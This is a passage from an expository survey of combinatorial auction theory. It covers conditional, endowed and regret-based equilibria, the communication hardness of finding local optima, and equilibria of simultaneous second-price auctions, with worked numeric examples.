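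In the three-bidder market, suppose bidder 1 gets a and b, bidder 3 gets c, and each item is priced at 1. Bidder 1 pays 2 for a bundle worth 2, and c would add nothing to it. Bidder 3 pays 1 for an item worth 1 and has no use for the other items. Bidder 2 gets nothing and would only break even by buying a or b. All three conditions hold, and welfare is 3.

These are not clearing prices, because bidder 1 would rather exchange a and b for c, which would raise its utility from 0 to 2 − 1 = 1. They can still support a conditional equilibrium, which only requires that no bidder gains by adding items to its bundle or giving up the whole bundle.

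With XOS bidders, any best allocation that assigns every item has supporting prices of this kind. Each item's price is its value in the additive valuation that gives the holder's bundle its full value, so each bundle costs what it is worth to its holder. If another bidder took a set of items A, the previous holders would lose at most p(A), because the items they keep are still worth at least their total price. The allocation is already the best possible, so the other bidder would gain at most p(A) and has no reason to buy A.

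Lehmann (2020), in *Quality of local equilibria in discrete exchange economies*, proves that every conditional equilibrium has at least half of the best fractional welfare, for any valuations. The proof follows the one for the item-by-item method in the previous section. The second condition again implies that adding a bundle T to a bidder's own bundle raises the bidder's value by at most p(T). The prices sum to at most the equilibrium welfare, because no bidder pays more than its bundle is worth and unsold items are free.

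Welfare can fall to exactly half the optimum, even in a market that has clearing prices. In an example from Lehmann, bidder 1 values a at 2 and b at 1, bidder 2 values a at 1 and b at 2, and neither values the pair at more than 2. Giving each bidder the item it likes less, at prices of 1 each, is a conditional equilibrium with a welfare of 2. Both bidders would gain by swapping, which would raise welfare to 4. Feldman and colleagues criticise conditional equilibrium because a bidder may prefer someone else's items at their current prices.

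Conditional equilibria can also fail to exist when items are complements. In the two-item market, if A gets both items, they can cost at most 3 together, but each must cost at least 2 to keep B from adding it. If B gets only one item, it costs at most 2 and the other must be free. If B gets both, they cost at most 2 together. Either way, A wants the pair because it costs less than the 3 A would pay.

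Lehmann therefore measures how closely an allocation and its prices meet the conditions. In a local equilibrium of quality (r, s), each bundle is worth at least r times its price to its buyer, and any extra items cost at least s times the value they would add for a bidder. The welfare is at least rs/(1 + rs) of the best fractional welfare. In the two-item market, if A buys the pair at 1.50 per item, A pays 3 for a pair it values at 3, so r is 1. B values an item at 2, so s is 1.50/2, or 0.75. The best fractional welfare is 3.50, so the bound guarantees 3/7 of that, or 1.50, while the actual welfare is 3.

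The quality of the equilibrium depends on how strong the complements are. Suppose no item adds more than k times as much to a bundle as it would add to a smaller bundle within it. The item-by-item method then yields a local equilibrium of quality (1, 1/k), with at least 1/(1 + k) of the best welfare, or a third when k = 2. The bound gives no useful guarantee for single-minded bidders, because the last item of a bundle can add the bundle's entire value after the earlier ones added nothing, so no finite k is large enough.

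For submodular bidders, k is 1, so the method finds a conditional equilibrium. Each item's price is the value it added when the auctioneer gave it out.

### Bidders who overvalue what they hold

A bidder might also decline to swap because it has become attached to what it owns. Psychologists and economists call this the endowment effect. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, half of the students in a class received a mug. The median owner asked $5.25 to sell it, while the median student without one offered $2.25.

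Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren build this effect into the bidders' valuations in *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect*. A bidder who holds S values any bundle T at

v(T) + (α − 1)·v(S ∩ T),

where α is at least 1. The bundle it already holds is then worth α times its original value, and what other items add to it stays the same. An allocation and prices are an endowed equilibrium if they form a Walrasian equilibrium for these new valuations.

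For the three-bidder market, take the same allocation and the same prices of 1. With a factor of 2, bidder 1's choices are:

| Bundle | Original value | Value to a bidder who holds a and b | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a or b alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c with a or b | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

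Bidder 1 now prefers to keep a and b. Bidder 3 values c at 2 and keeps it, and bidder 2 still cannot gain by buying. A factor of 4/3 is enough to support this allocation if the price of c rises to 4/3. The same factor works in the two-item market, where A then values the pair at 4 and buys both items at a price of 2 each.

For submodular bidders, a factor of 2 supports every local optimum, meaning an allocation of all the items in which moving a single item from one bidder to another never raises welfare. Price each item at what its holder would lose without it. For a bidder who holds S, and for any other bundle T,

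v(T) ≤ v(S) + p(T \ S) and v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S) − p(S \ T).

The first inequality holds because no item from another bidder can add more than its price, or moving it would raise welfare. By submodularity, adding several items at once does not help either. The second holds because dropping several items costs the bidder at least the sum of their separate losses. Adding the two inequalities and subtracting p(T) gives

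v(T) + v(S ∩ T) − p(T) ≤ 2v(S) − p(S).

The left side is the bidder's utility from T with a factor of 2, and the right side is its utility from S, so S is a demanded bundle.

An endowed equilibrium with factor α has at least 1/α of the best fractional welfare. Under the new valuations, the equilibrium has α times its original welfare, and by the first welfare theorem no fractional allocation has more. The new values are never below the original ones, so the original fractional optimum is also at most α times the equilibrium's original welfare. With α = 1, this is the ordinary first welfare theorem.

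In some markets with two submodular bidders, every allocation needs a factor of at least 1.5, so the smallest factor that works for all submodular markets lies between 1.5 and 2. No fixed factor works for all markets with XOS bidders. Suppose two bidders each value any one of three items at 100, any two at 100.01 and all three at 102. Every item must be sold, because an unsold item would be free and both bidders would want it.

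- If one bidder has all three items, each must cost at least 100 to keep the other from buying. Two of them together add only 2 to the third, so the holder keeps them only if 2α is at least 200.
- If one bidder has two items and the other has one, the first keeps both only if each costs at most 0.01α. The second bidder would gain 2 from adding both, so they must cost at least 2 together.

In both cases, α must be at least 100. Other values of this kind push the factor as high as we like.

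Ezra, Feldman and Friedler (2019), in *A General Framework for Endowment Effects in Combinatorial Markets*, attribute this failure to the formula. A bidder who holds two nearly interchangeable items loses little by giving one up, even if the bidder doubles the value of what it holds. They propose a stronger effect called absolute loss, in which a bidder who gives up a set of items feels the ordinary loss plus the full value those items would have alone. In the example, the holder of two items would feel a loss of 0.01 + 100 on giving one up, so each item can cost about 50 and the best allocation becomes an equilibrium.

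With absolute loss, every best allocation among XOS bidders has supporting prices, and every equilibrium has at least half of the best possible welfare. The holder of a bundle values the whole bundle at only twice its original value. For subadditive bidders, Ezra and colleagues proved that an equilibrium may not exist even if the effect inflates values by a factor of order √m. An effect that grows in proportion to the number of items held would guarantee an equilibrium for all valuations, but they consider an effect that large unreasonable.

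Auction bidders may not behave this way. The experiments concerned people who already owned a mug, while bidders hold items only provisionally until the sale ends. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren cite a theory by Kőszegi and Rabin, which suggests that the effect appears only when people don't expect to trade. They also suggest that the effect could reflect the cost of switching instead of a bias. For instance, a company that has built infrastructure at one location would lose that investment by moving to another.

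### Bidders who miss some utility

Duguet and colleagues keep the bidders' true values and the item prices, and still require unsold items to have price zero. They instead measure each bidder's regret, which is the utility the bidder misses by not receiving a demanded bundle. An allocation and prices that meet the zero-price requirement form a Δ-regret equilibrium if the bidders' regrets add up to at most Δ. A Walrasian equilibrium is the case Δ = 0.

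The least total regret equals the integrality gap when extra items never lower a bundle's value. As before, f(p) is the sum of the bidders' best utilities and all the item prices, and we can again assume that every item has a holder. The bidders' actual utilities then add up to W − P, where W is welfare and P is the sum of the prices, so total regret is f(p) − W. The minimum of f is the best fractional welfare, and the maximum of W is the best welfare with whole bundles, so the least total regret is the difference between the two.

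The gap is 0.50 in both markets. In the two-item market, suppose both prices are 1.50 and A gets the pair. A's utility is 0, and it can do no better at these prices, but B gets nothing when one item would have given it a utility of 0.50. In the three-bidder market, suppose the prices of a, b and c are 0.50, 0.50 and 1. If bidder 1 gets a and b and bidder 3 gets c, neither can do better, but bidder 2 falls 0.50 short of the utility it could get at these prices. If the auctioneer gives b to bidder 2 instead, bidder 1 falls 0.50 short.

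Total regret can be low even when the result is unreasonable for one bidder. In the three-pairs market, where each bidder would pay 1 for a different pair, the least total regret is 0.50. The seller reaches it by charging 0.50 per item, selling one bidder its pair, and making another bidder pay 0.50 for the remaining item, which is useless alone. If the remaining item instead stays unsold at a price of zero, the total regret is at least 1.

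Another approach is to count the dissatisfied bidders. *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* cites a result that single-minded bidders always have an equilibrium in which at least two-thirds of them get a demanded bundle. In the three-pairs market, if a costs 1 and the other items are free, the bidder who wants a and b buys them, the bidder who wants a and c is indifferent, and only the bidder who wants b and c is dissatisfied.

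A market's regret depends on its gap, which may be large. Suppose there are 100 bidders, with one item for every pair of them, and each bidder would pay 1 for all 99 items that belong to its pairs. Any two bidders want one item in common, so only one can win and the best welfare is 1. Giving every bidder half of its bundle yields 50. Total regret is therefore at least 49 at any item prices, even though each bidder can work out its demand with a single comparison. This simplifies a network example from Duguet and colleagues.

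They also adapt Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen's argument to show that computational hardness rules out low-regret equilibria in some markets. Suppose demand queries are easy to answer for some class of valuations, but it is NP-hard to estimate the best welfare to within a share ε. If P ≠ NP, some market in the class has no equilibrium with total regret of at most ε times the best fractional welfare. If every market had one, solving the linear program would estimate the best welfare to within that share in polynomial time.

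Approximation methods, by contrast, put upper limits on total regret. If an allocation achieves at least 63.2% of the best fractional welfare, and the auctioneer gives out any leftover items and uses the dual prices, total regret is at most 36.8% of the best fractional welfare. The rounding method for XOS bidders achieves this on average. For subadditive bidders, some equilibrium always has total regret of at most half the best fractional welfare. Finding the least regret is as hard as finding the best allocation, because only a best allocation achieves it.

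This link between regret and welfare requires that bidders can discard items. Duguet and colleagues give an example of a market without this assumption, where the best allocation is worth 1.50 and has a regret of at least 2.50, while another allocation is worth only 1 but has a regret of 1.50.

Regret also limits how much welfare an auction can have lost. For a fixed supply, the loss is at most the bidders' total regret plus the total price of the unsold items. Milgrom and Watt published this bound in 2026, and Duguet and colleagues relate their results to it. In the opening section's example, every bidder was content at prices of 4.50 for a and 5 for b, but b went unsold. The bound is therefore 5, the price of b, and the actual loss was 4. An auctioneer can calculate the bound from demand queries and the values of the bundles it sold, without knowing the best allocation.

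### Why local optima are hard to find

When bidders are submodular, every local optimum is part of an endowed equilibrium with factor 2. An auctioneer can find a local optimum by starting with any allocation and moving single items between bidders as long as each move raises welfare. This process must end because there are finitely many allocations, but it can take exponentially many moves.

Babichenko and colleagues proved that any method of finding a local optimum can require communication exponential in the number of items, even with two submodular bidders and a randomized protocol. Nisan and Segal derived their bounds for the best allocation from the communication needed to verify it. That approach cannot work here, because two bidders can verify a local optimum just by reporting how much each item adds to their bundles.

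An auction with two bidders and five items shows how the problem becomes a search through a network. Suppose each bidder's value depends mainly on how many items they get, and each extra item adds less than the one before. Every local optimum then gives two items to one bidder and three to the other. Small adjustments to the values determine which of these allocations are best.

Each allocation is labelled by its two-item bundle, regardless of which bidder holds it. Each bidder has a private number for every label, and this number is the bidder's adjustment whether it holds the two-item bundle or the other three items. When one item moves out of the three-item bundle, the two items left there become the new label, which shares no item with the old one. Each of the ten labels is therefore linked to three others, and a local optimum is a label whose two private numbers add up to at least as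 much as those of any neighbour. With more items, the network has exponentially many labels, but each still has few neighbours.

To show that this search is hard, Babichenko and colleagues start from a puzzle on a network of one-way links. Every node is true or false, nodes without incoming links are true, and nodes without outgoing links are false. Somewhere there must be a false node whose predecessors are all true, and the task is to find one. One party has three possible entries for each node, and the other knows which entry counts. Göös and Pitassi had proved that this can take communication of order √N in a network of N nodes. The rest of the proof has three steps:

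1. Turn the puzzle into a search for a local maximum in which one party knows every node's value and the other knows which nodes are off limits.
2. Embed the network from that search in the network of bundles.
3. Show that the search stays about as hard when each party has a number for every node and the goal is a local maximum of the sum.

For the network of bundles, the resulting bound grows like the fourth root of the number of labels. The bound is therefore exponential in the number of items, but for 41 items the fourth root is only about 720, so the theorem gives only a weak bound for auctions of that size.

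Local optima are hard to find, but the item-by-item method finds a conditional equilibrium, which need not be a local optimum, with a modest number of value queries. For endowed equilibria, Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren found a fast method that works only with a factor that is typically huge. They left open whether a fast method can work with a small factor, even for budget-additive bidders.

Ezra and colleagues avoid this problem by combining endowment with packages. If holding a bundle at least doubles its value, their algorithm can start from any allocation and find an equilibrium with at least as much welfare, whereas the packaging procedure without endowment gives up half of the starting welfare. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with value queries for submodular bidders and with demand queries for all valuations.

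### Selling every item separately at the same time

A seller can also let the bidders set the prices. In a simultaneous second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid on each item, and each item goes to its highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid on it. Bidders cannot bid on bundles, so their bids may not express what they want. The bids form an equilibrium if no bidder can gain by changing its own bids.

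Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira, who first studied these equilibria, assumed that a bidder's bids on any set of items never add up to more than the set is worth to the bidder. They proved that every such equilibrium has at least half of the best possible welfare if the bidders' valuations are submodular or XOS.

The three-bidder market has an equilibrium of this kind. Bidder 1 bids 1 each on a and b, bidder 3 bids 1 on c, and all other bids are zero. Bidder 1 wins a and b, bidder 3 wins c, and nobody pays anything. This is the allocation from the conditional equilibrium, with the winning bids in place of the prices. Bidder 1 no longer gains by exchanging a and b for c, because it would have to pay 1 for c, while a and b are free, and its utility would fall from 2 to 1.

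When bidders have submodular valuations, every local optimum is part of an equilibrium of this auction, but some equilibria are not local optima. Suppose bidder 1 values a alone, b alone, or both together at 2, and bidder 2 values only a, at 1. If bidder 1 bids 2 on a and nothing on b, it can win both items for free, and bidder 2 cannot gain by outbidding it. Moving a to bidder 2 would raise welfare from 2 to 3, but bidder 1 has no reason to lower its bid.

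This extra freedom can make equilibria easier to find than local optima. *On the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2018) uses a procedure in which bidders steal items from each other. Each bidder orders its items and bids on each one the value that item adds to the ones before it. Another bidder steals an item if the item would add more than this bid to the value of its own bundle. Every steal raises welfare, so the final equilibrium has at least as much welfare as the starting allocation.

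The number of steals depends on how the bidders order their items. Suppose one of two submodular bidders holds an item and has the higher stand-alone value for it. If that bidder puts the item first, they bid its full stand-alone value, so the other bidder never wants to steal it and the procedure can set it aside. If neither bidder holds such an item, the next steal must move an item to the bidder with the higher stand-alone value for it. The procedure therefore needs at most m steals.

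With n bidders, the number of steals can grow like mⁿ, so the method takes polynomial time only if the number of bidders is fixed. For budget-additive bidders, a different order makes it fast for any number of bidders.

Subadditive bidders may have no equilibrium. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that even when one is known to exist, finding it can take exponential communication. XOS bidders always have an equilibrium, but the researchers could not determine how hard it is to find. In the known procedure, each bidder bids according to an additive valuation that gives its bundle full value, and the others respond with their favourite bundles. The procedure can take exponentially many steps even with two submodular bidders.

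Dobzinski and colleagues also ruled out a broader group of fast methods for XOS bidders. These are deterministic methods that use value queries, demand queries and XOS queries, which return an additive valuation that gives a chosen bundle its full value. If the final bids must always match the answers to XOS queries, such a method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. A fast method would have to choose the bids some other way, as the stealing procedure does for submodular bidders by choosing the order of the items.
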